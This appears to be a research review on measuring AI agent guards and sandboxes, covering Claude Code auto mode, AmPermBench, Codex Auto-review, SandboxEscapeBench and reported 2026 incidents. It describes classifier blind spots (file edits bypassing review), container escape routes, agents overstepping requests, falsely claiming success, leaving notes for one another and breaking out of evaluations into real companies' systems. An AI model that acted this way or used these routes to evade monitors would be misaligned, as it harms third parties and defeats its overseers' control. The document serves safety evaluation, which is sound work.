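Over long runs, the product of the ratios can become very large or very small. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100, and a ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.000014. If one harmful run among 1,000 has the larger weight, it alone adds 9.1 to the estimated harm rate, even though the true rate cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate at or below 1, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on that run.

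*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses a version that avoids the long product. It needs one ratio for each pair of situation and action, comparing how often each policy reaches that situation and takes that action. The logs must still contain every pair that the new policy can reach. If the old policy never produces one of them, collecting more logs from it does not help. A steering guard causes this problem because the situation "the guard has just refused my payment" never occurs in unguarded logs.

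Their remedy is to add a small number of live trials, or probes, aimed at the gaps. They choose the probes to reduce a measure of mismatch:

mismatch = sum over all pairs of (share under the new policy)² ÷ (share in the data)

The mismatch is 1 when the data match the new policy exactly, and it grows without limit as a needed pair's share of the data approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimate's squared error that is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs.

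As a simplified example, suppose the new policy would meet situations A and B equally often, but only 10 of 1,000 logged runs involve B. The mismatch is 0.25 ÷ 0.99 + 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 25.3. Adding 100 probes that all reach B raises B's share of the runs to 10% and lowers the mismatch to about 2.8. These 1,100 runs have the same error bound as 10,000 ordinary logged runs.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and driving logs, but not on language-model agents. The method also requires the new policy's action probabilities, which are hard to obtain for many commercial models. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on the logs and simulates the new agent's runs inside it, which avoids probability ratios. The model may have to predict the environment's replies to actions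 missing from the logs, so poor coverage remains a problem.

### SafeMCP: some guards scored on logs, others run live

In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) divided their evaluation by type of guard. SafeMCP runs on the server that supplies an agent with tools. It predicts the state that the agent's next call would lead to, removes tools that could cause harm from that state, and blocks the call if the state is already unsafe. The agent continues with the remaining tools, so SafeMCP is a steering guard.

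One of the tests used 144 cases from ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the tools. The researchers first ran the agent on every case without a guard, and GPT-4o classified each run as safe or unsafe. They scored six stop-only guards on these recordings. They ran SafeMCP and another steering guard, RL-Guard, live on the same cases, because both change what the agent does next. For all of them they report two rates:

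safety = 1 − (unsafe runs that the guard did not flag ÷ all runs)

utility = runs that pass the usefulness check ÷ all runs

The safety rate differs from the detection rate because it also counts runs that were safe without a guard. With GPT-4o as the agent, 42% of unguarded runs were safe, so a guard that flagged nothing would score 0.42. AgentMonitor's score of 0.81 corresponds to detecting about two thirds of the unsafe runs.

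| Guard | Tested on | Safety (GPT-4o) | Utility (GPT-4o) | Safety (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Utility (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Logs | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Safiron | Logs | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ChainGuard | Logs | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| AgentMonitor | Logs | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| RL-Guard | Live | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
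| SafeMCP | Live | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The division is sound in principle, and SafeMCP's lead over the log-scored guards with GPT-4o is large, but the comparison is less exact than it looks in the table. The safety formula has no term for timing, so a stop-only guard may get credit for a flag that comes after the damage. If the same formula applies unchanged to the live runs, a steering guard may get credit for a run in which it intervened once and the agent still did harm. The researchers also removed the hints that RL-Guard normally gives the agent, so that no guard would influence the agent's reasoning. That change may partly explain RL-Guard's low utility with GPT-4o.

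With GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 has a safety rate of 0.41, below the 0.42 for no guard. Under the formula, this is impossible if both figures come from the same recordings and the same verdicts. The gap could be a single run out of 144, or rounding. But small errors matter near the top of the scale, where 0.99 means one or two unsafe runs. People who checked GPT-4o's safety verdicts on 144 cases disagreed with about three.

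In the ToolEmu results, no stop-only guard has a higher utility than the unguarded agent, as the shortened-run argument requires. Wang and colleagues ran every guard live on their other two benchmarks, and the results on one of them suggest how a live test can depart from that argument. PowerSeeking Bench has 112 prompts that tempt an agent to acquire more access than it needs. On it, a Gemini Flash agent had a utility of 0.12 without a guard and 0.22 with either ChainGuard or NeMoGuard. Cutting runs short cannot produce that increase. The agent may have done better by chance in the new runs, or the judge may have accepted a refusal as the desired behaviour. A direct check would be to run a stop-only guard live on the 144 ToolEmu cases and compare the result with its score from the logs, but the paper does not include one.

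### Do guards keep their ranking?

Even if a log-based score is wrong in absolute terms, a developer could still use it to choose between guards if the best guard on recordings is also the best live. There is little evidence that it is. *StepGuard* scored the same guards on finished traces and on single proposed actions. ShieldAgent had a higher average accuracy than TS-Guard on finished traces (76.4% against 71.5%), but on single actions TS-Guard reached 84.0% and ShieldAgent only 60.8%. The choice of test sets may explain some of the reversal, since TS-Guard's developers also built both sets of single actions. Still, a live guard has to judge proposed actions, so a ranking based on finished traces is a poor guide to which one to install.

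OSGuard offers a closer comparison because it uses the same guard interface for recorded actions and full tasks. Of its 324 recorded actions, 49 come from ordinary desktop tasks and 58 come from recorded runs of the tasks it also uses live, which each contain a tempting unsafe shortcut. Gemini 3 Pro Preview proposed the other 217 as next steps for an agent interrupted partway through a task.

| Guard model | All 324 actions | Ordinary tasks (49) | Proposed by Gemini (217) | Shortcut tasks (58) |
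|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 88% | 59% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 62% | 43% |

Gemini's overall lead depends heavily on actions that Gemini proposed. People assigned the labels used for scoring, but Gemini may find its own proposals easier to recognise as out of place. It classified only half of the actions in the shortcut tasks correctly. That result fits its small effect in the live test (two fewer unsafe runs out of 45) better than its overall accuracy of 80% does.

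A guard's average accuracy over all actions can also hide errors on the few that cause harm. In one of the shortcut tasks, the user asks the agent to export a spreadsheet, but the default location already contains a different file with the same name. Most of the agent's clicks are harmless, and the run becomes unsafe when the agent overwrites that file. A guard that judges all the other clicks correctly but allows the overwrite has high accuracy, even though it fails to prevent the harm.

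Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan attached only Gemini, the overall leader, to the running agent, so we don't know whether the ranking would have held with a live agent. GPT-5.1 was ahead on the recorded actions from the shortcut tasks, but by only about 4 actions out of 58, which could easily be chance.

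## Do scores on synthetic traces hold for real agent actions?

Anthropic has scored one guard on both synthetic attacks and real agent actions, and outside researchers have tested it on a third kind of case. The guard is a classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action, but in auto mode the classifier decides instead. Auto mode began as an option, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

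Auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic attacks, 17% of the real unsafe actions and 81% of the unsafe actions in the outside test. A score on one kind of case can therefore be a bad predictor of the score on another. It is much harder to say how much of the difference comes from using synthetic traces.

### What the classifier receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and calls that match a narrow rule the user has set. It also allows file edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the project's version history. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project.

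The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's published description) that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the tools' replies, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate probe scans those replies and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

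This makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but it also hides relevant facts. Suppose the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4812. The classifier cannot tell whether the agent learned from a search that job 4812 belongs to the user or guessed.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tools' replies, it did worse on a test set of real unsafe actions. Leaving those out along with the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

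### Why the second stage adds misses

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

The agent then receives the reason and can try another approach, so auto mode is a steering guard. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

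In March 2026, Anthropic published scores for the filter alone and for both stages together. "Exfiltration" here means sending private data to an outside destination, and an "overeager" action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
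| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |

The reasoning stage can release an action that the filter flagged, but it cannot catch one that the filter passed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate:

miss rate = 1 − (share of unsafe actions the filter flags × share of those flags the reasoning stage upholds)

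Together, the two stages let through 1 − 0.934 × 0.89, or about 17%, of the overeager actions. The second stage is useful because it releases a far larger share of harmless actions than of dangerous ones. It releases 810 (95%) of the 850 false alarms that the filter raises in 10,000 calls, but only about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic attacks that the filter caught.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Reasoning may add misses partly because it gives the model more opportunity to produce such justifications. There is less opportunity with exfiltration attempts, since users rarely say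 anything that sounds like permission to send passwords to a stranger.

### How Anthropic chose the real cases

The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic employees. Anthropic does not explain how it established that the calls were harmless, or whether they include calls that skip the classifier. Including those calls would lower the false alarm rate. Even at 0.4%, false alarms add up over a long session.

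The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. An unsafe action that nobody noticed could not enter the set, so the true miss rate on all overeager actions could be higher. The set is also small: nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over repeated runs.)

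Anthropic also used this set during development to tune the filter and choose what information the classifier receives, so the 17% is a less independent result than it would be on fresh cases. Still, Anthropic calls it "the honest number", and it deserves more weight than the 5.7% for anyone worried about an agent exceeding its instructions.

### AmPermBench: ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but it is unclear what the agent may act on. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four kinds of routine technical work: cancelling jobs, deleting files left by earlier jobs, deleting code branches and restarting services. The prompts vary in how precisely they specify the target, how much a mistake could affect and whether the systems are for development or live use.

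For each prompt, the researchers wrote an answer key that lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. In one task, the agent may cancel a job named "job-dev-4812-a" but not "job-dev-4812-s". Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out each task once with simulated command-line tools and attempted 253 actions in total that would change something. A Claude Opus model then compared each action with the key.

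| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate is 81.0% (115 of 142), and the false alarm rate is 19.8% (22 of 111). Labelling errors probably explain little of this. On a sample of 50 actions, the model's labels matched human ones closely (a kappa of 0.82), and reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

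Some of the misses were actions that the classifier never examined. When the agent could not find the expected command to delete a stored file, it often edited the project file that recorded what was in storage, which had the same effect in the simulation. Auto mode allows such edits without consulting the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses.

Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe how Google DeepMind separates a monitor's coverage (the share of activity it examines) from its recall (the share of misaligned behaviour it catches). A similar split works here. The classifier examined 91 of the 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 27 of those 91:

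share blocked = 91/142 × 27/91 = 64.1% × 29.7% ≈ 19.0%

Leaving out the edits lowers AmPermBench's miss rate from 81% to 70.3%, so they account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between that 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Even if the classifier had examined and blocked all 51 unauthorised edits, it would still have missed 64 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 45%. Leaving out the edits also raises the false alarm rate from 19.8% to 31.9%, because the authorised edits had all counted as correct decisions.

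The remaining errors suggest that the classifier responded to how drastic a command looked. It rarely flagged the deletion of one precisely named branch outside the user's authority, but it often flagged commands that deleted several at once. The four kinds of work differed in this respect, which partly confounds the comparison. On live systems, the classifier missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions even though its false alarm rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2% on development systems. To do better, it would need information about which targets belonged to the user, which is often in the tool replies that Anthropic removes.

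Some of the false alarms may be disagreements about what auto mode should block. Anthropic wants it to block an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name, because the user may have meant another one. If the agent happens to pick the right job, AmPermBench counts the block as a false alarm. In the job-cancelling tasks, the answer key lists the same authorised targets no matter how precisely the prompt specifies them.

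The share of actions that bypass the classifier also depends on how the researchers built the environment. They stored the state of jobs and files inside the project folder, where an edit could change it. Many real systems keep such records on a remote server, although teams that manage infrastructure through configuration files would face a similar problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) still found the bypass in a later version of Claude Code, using a different model as the classifier.

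Outside tests of auto mode are also limited because Anthropic has not released its source code. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, therefore had to measure it inside Claude Code. The researchers put each test call in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and recorded auto mode's verdict when the agent proposed the call. The classifier judged only the calls that the agent proposed, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the other defences' scores. When the researchers put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, probably because the classifier treated the message as consent.

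### What the three miss rates can show

The three test sets differ in several ways at once.

| | Synthetic exfiltration | Real overeager actions | AmPermBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5.7% | 17% | 81% |
| Danger | Private data leaks | Agent exceeds the request | Agent changes the wrong target |
| Source of the actions | Written for the test | Agent in real work | Agent in a simulation |
| Basis for the "unsafe" label | Attack by design | Employee's refusal or later check | Answer key, applied by a model |
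| Selection | Chosen types of attack | Actions that someone noticed | Prompts designed to be ambiguous |

How much context the classifier needs explains the miss rates better than realism alone. Sending a password to an unknown address looks wrong in almost any session, but deleting a branch may be fine or harmful depending on who owns it. If realism alone drove the miss rate, AmPermBench's rate should fall between the other two, rather than far above both, because a real agent chose its actions but the tasks and systems were artificial.

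Isolating the effect of synthetic data would require synthetic overeager actions that resemble the 52 real ones, labelled by the same people and judged by the same version of the classifier. None of these evaluations includes that comparison. The gap between 5.7% and 17% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due entirely to the different dangers tested.

None of the three figures gives the miss rate in everyday use either, because that rate depends on how often each danger occurs. In an invented example where 10% of unsafe actions resemble the exfiltration set, 80% the overeager set and 10% AmPermBench, the overall miss rate would be about 22%. If AmPermBench's share were 50% and the overeager share 40%, it would be about 48%. Ji and colleagues rightly attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's to different workloads, but they describe the 17% as a rate on production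 traffic. It comes from 52 selected actions, and a random sample of traffic would probably contain very few unsafe ones.

Synthetic traces may still be useful for choosing between monitors. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) studied monitors that look for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues aims its users would reject. It ranked monitor prompts on synthetic traces from two pipelines, then tested the worst, middle and best from each in more realistic environments. The order held for one pipeline. For the other, the best prompt did slightly worse than the middle one, but the difference was small enough to be chance. This is more encouraging than the reversals in StepGuard's results, but it only supports using synthetic traces to rank monitors, not to estimate their error rates.

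### Planted commands in front of human reviewers

Anthropic's next major evaluation of auto mode does not mention AmPermBench. It comes closest to replying when it changes the baseline from perfect decisions to the decisions users actually make. In March, Anthropic had argued that a 17% miss rate was a big improvement on having no checks but arguably worse than careful human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many users do not read them carefully.

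To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

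Anthropic published the totals and the numbers of disagreements, from which the other cells follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89.0%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which suggests that reviewers like these would add little as a second check.

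That is strong evidence against routine approval by tired users. It is weaker evidence about experts protecting their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment made for the study and had less to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study does not test ambiguous cases like those in AmPermBench. Anthropic does not report the study's false alarm rate or how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 trials would be weaker evidence of how auto mode handles new ones.

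In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a short commentary on Anthropic's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that it still let through 11% of the harmful commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Attacks added to real work, and sessions from real use

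In another test in Anthropic's August evaluation, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into traces of real coding work. After seeing some of the attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

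On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It doesn't report whether false alarms changed, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more actions overall. An attacker who adapts to a guard can also find weaknesses that a fixed test set doesn't cover.

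Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what the guard contributes.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

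Unlike the miss rates, this comparison measures real harm, but the guard may not have caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocked something, the auto mode group will contain more sessions without harm, which lowers its percentage.

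### Other developers' monitors

OpenAI has published figures for a similar guard in Codex, its own coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and must ask permission for actions outside it. In Auto-review mode, a second agent decides on these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 internal actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review refused 7 of the other 720.

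Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it refused would be its false alarm rate if every user decision had been correct. But 86% of testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, so some of Auto-review's refusals may have been right.

Trębacz and colleagues measured detection on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's guard missed 17% of real ones. The two tests covered a similar danger, but they differed in the guard and the definition of the danger as well as in the kind of data.

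Within the prompt injection test, the miss rate depended heavily on which attacks were counted. Auto-review missed 0.7% of attacks in three categories, such as leaking passwords. It missed 9.8% across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers often agreed with its decision to allow the extra cases because the harm was minor.

OpenAI has also tested a monitor by recreating real incidents. While using a model that works on its own for long periods, the company found unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had not captured, and paused internal access. It then added a monitor that reviews the whole trace and can pause the session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company recreated a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards.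 The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

OpenAI gives no rates for this test, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in each new run. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so the test is a useful check that they handle known failures but gives little indication of how they would handle new ones.

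Google DeepMind has examined far more real activity. Shah and Flynn describe a prototype monitor that reviewed a million coding tasks after the agent had finished them. Most flagged events came from an agent misunderstanding the request or being overeager, so Anthropic's 52 overeager actions look more relevant than its synthetic attacks. Google DeepMind names recall as one of its main measures but has not published a figure with these results. Estimating recall would require people to review a random sample of unflagged tasks, most of which would probably contain nothing wrong.

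## How can an agent be run with no outside consequences?

To find out what a guard prevents, researchers need to run the agent in a sandbox with the guard turned off. Only the sandbox then separates the agent from the outside world, so its isolation must work without any other safeguard.

A tester can imitate the agent's tools with a language model, write a program that models a small world, or run real software inside an isolated computer. The choice affects how realistic the test is and how the tester finds out whether the agent did harm.

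### Imitated tools, programmed worlds and real software

ToolEmu, the environment behind SafeMCP's 144 cases, is an early example of imitated tools. A language model writes each tool reply from a description of the tool and the history of the run. When the agent sends a payment, no money can move because no real bank is involved. A tester can add a new tool by describing it.

When a language model simulates the agent's tools, its replies may be inconsistent. It might report a balance of €20,000, accept a transfer of €9,000 and then report €20,000 again. It might also accept a call that a real bank would reject. There is no database to inspect afterwards, so a second model usually reads the trace and judges whether the actions would have caused harm. An error by either model can change the result. One remedy is to keep balances and permissions in an ordinary program and let the language model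 write only free text, such as an email from a supplier.

An agent that is too dangerous to have real tools can still be tested with simulated ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. Researchers then tested it in scenarios where another language model simulated every tool call. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The test put no one at risk and showed what an unsafe agent would attempt, but not whether its attacks would succeed against real defences, because a language model decided what each attack achieved.

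A programmed world replaces the invented replies with code. For the invoice agent, it could be a small database of suppliers and balances, with functions that read and change it. A transfer of €9,000 always lowers the balance by €9,000, and the tester can restore the database before the next run. The tester can measure harm without a judge model by checking the changes to the database against a list of permitted ones. This check misses harm that leaves the database unchanged, such as reading a password and sending it to a stranger, so the program should also log every function call.

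A programmed world is limited to the actions and consequences that someone wrote. In AmPermBench, for example, the file edits that bypassed the classifier occurred partly because of how the researchers had built the simulation.

Letting the agent use real software makes the test most realistic, because the agent encounters real errors, permissions and side effects. Testers usually run the software in a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of the computer but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an agent that takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the real computer. With either one, the tester can inspect the files and databases after a run and restore a saved copy for the next.

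| | Imitated tools | Programmed world | Real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps harm inside | The tools do not exist | The tools change only the program's own data | A container or virtual machine, network rules and limited credentials |
| Main loss of realism | Replies can be inconsistent or impossible | Only the programmed actions and consequences exist | Outside services and people are missing or fake |
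| How the tester detects harm | A judge model reads the trace | Final data and a log of calls | Final files and data, with system and network logs |

An agent that works only with imitated tools or in a programmed world is harmless unless someone connects a real tool by mistake. Isolating an agent that uses real software requires many settings to be right at the same time.

### Settings that do not take effect

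Real software can be isolated in several layers. The compute layer separates the agent's programs from the computer that hosts them. File rules limit what the programs can read and write, and network rules limit which addresses they can contact. Credentials determine what the agent can do at those addresses. Logging only records what happens, but the tester needs it to tell whether the other layers worked.

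A layer of isolation may be configured but not active when the agent runs. GitLab, a software development platform, can run coding agents in a sandbox that blocks access to unlisted websites and to the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox software is missing or cannot start, the agent by default runs without it. The log contains a warning, but without the network rules the agent can contact anything its host machine can.

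Administrators can require the sandbox, so that a run fails if it cannot start. But GitLab only checks that a command with the right name exists, and a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab's documentation warns that the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. A firewall on the host machine, which GitLab suggests for runs without the sandbox, is more dependable because it works whether or not the sandbox has started.

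The other layers have similar gaps. GitLab warns that the setup script runs outside the sandbox, with the access token of whoever started the run. Someone who can edit a project's configuration can therefore influence what runs under a colleague's identity. The GitLab issue *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* noted that the agent could overwrite the sandbox's settings file. Overwriting it would not have changed a session already running, and the current documentation puts the file in a protected folder.

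Even when GitLab's sandbox works as intended, it always lets the agent contact the company's GitLab server, because the agent is meant to do real work. To test an unsafe agent, a company would need a copy of that server with nothing of value on it. More generally, InfoQ (2026) points out that an agent does not need unrestricted network access if it can find an unintended path through a service the sandbox allows.

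### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can break out of containers. In each of the 18 tasks in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, an agent starts in a container with a known weakness and is told to escape. The researchers put a short piece of text in a file outside the container, and the agent succeeds only if it submits that exact text. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so an agent that escapes is still isolated from the researchers' systems.

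Eight tasks involve the software that runs containers and its settings, six involve the kernel, and four involve the software that manages many containers at once. Each model attempted each task five times.

| Model | Share of runs that escaped |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

Models escaped most often when the weakness was a careless setting, such as a container with more privileges than it needed. These tasks would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model escaped at the two hardest.

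Within about two months of the benchmark's release, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every task. It had up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per run, compared with 2.5 million in the original tests, so the improvement did not come from the model alone. It failed in 14 runs, about 16% if it made all 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox crashed while the agent was trying to escape.

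In the original tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so a short test can understate what an agent will manage in a long run. Many of these runs cost about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap.

Marchand and colleagues planted only known weaknesses, told the agents to find them and used no active monitoring, so these figures do not estimate the chance that an agent will escape from a well-maintained sandbox. The scores also reflect both an agent's ability to escape and its willingness to try. GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor, and the researchers suggest that training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But it also gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal, so some of the drop may come from it declining to escape.

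The flag let the researchers measure escapes without relying on the agent's account. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that they checked for false claims. However, a correct flag did not prove that the agent had escaped in the intended way. Although the researchers were specialists building a test of isolation, they had unknowingly left four other routes open, and agents found them. Some of these routes relied on default login details left in the virtual machine. The researchers looked for such routes by reading the traces of successful runs, then closed them.

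Marchand and colleagues recommend assuming by default that an ordinary container is insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and privileges.

### OpenAI: an exit through a shared service

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, much as a tester switches off a guard to compare an agent's behavior with and without it.

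OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe how the company intended to isolate its agents. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access, and agents in different runs were not supposed to communicate. OpenAI gave agents access to Artifactory, a package service hosted inside the company, so that they could install software. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many runs used the same login for it.

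In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Artifactory went down on 4 July. OpenAI removed the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out through Artifactory.

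According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process users' datasets) between 11 and 13 July. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service. They gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

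The layers failed separately. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them tried to contact the internet directly and was blocked by the network rules, but it then got out through Artifactory, which the rules allowed it to contact.

Multiplying failure rates can therefore make a sandbox look safer than it is. If a virtual machine and a network rule each failed in one run in 1,000, independently of each other, both would fail together in one run in a million. But a shared service can provide a way around the network rule for every run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated. Their runs were not independent either, because an agent that found a weakness could tell the others.

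OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and has added a second set of network controls outside the sandbox. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact. It requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning and actions during all training and evaluation that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

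OpenAI also tested guards on traces recorded during the incident. It found that Auto-review, its guard for coding agents, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace it tested. Its current monitors of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. These are offline results, so they do not show what the agents would have done after a refusal. OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the results are less informative about a new kind of incident.

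### Anthropic: an open connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises set up by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, so the agents did not have to escape from anything.

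In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

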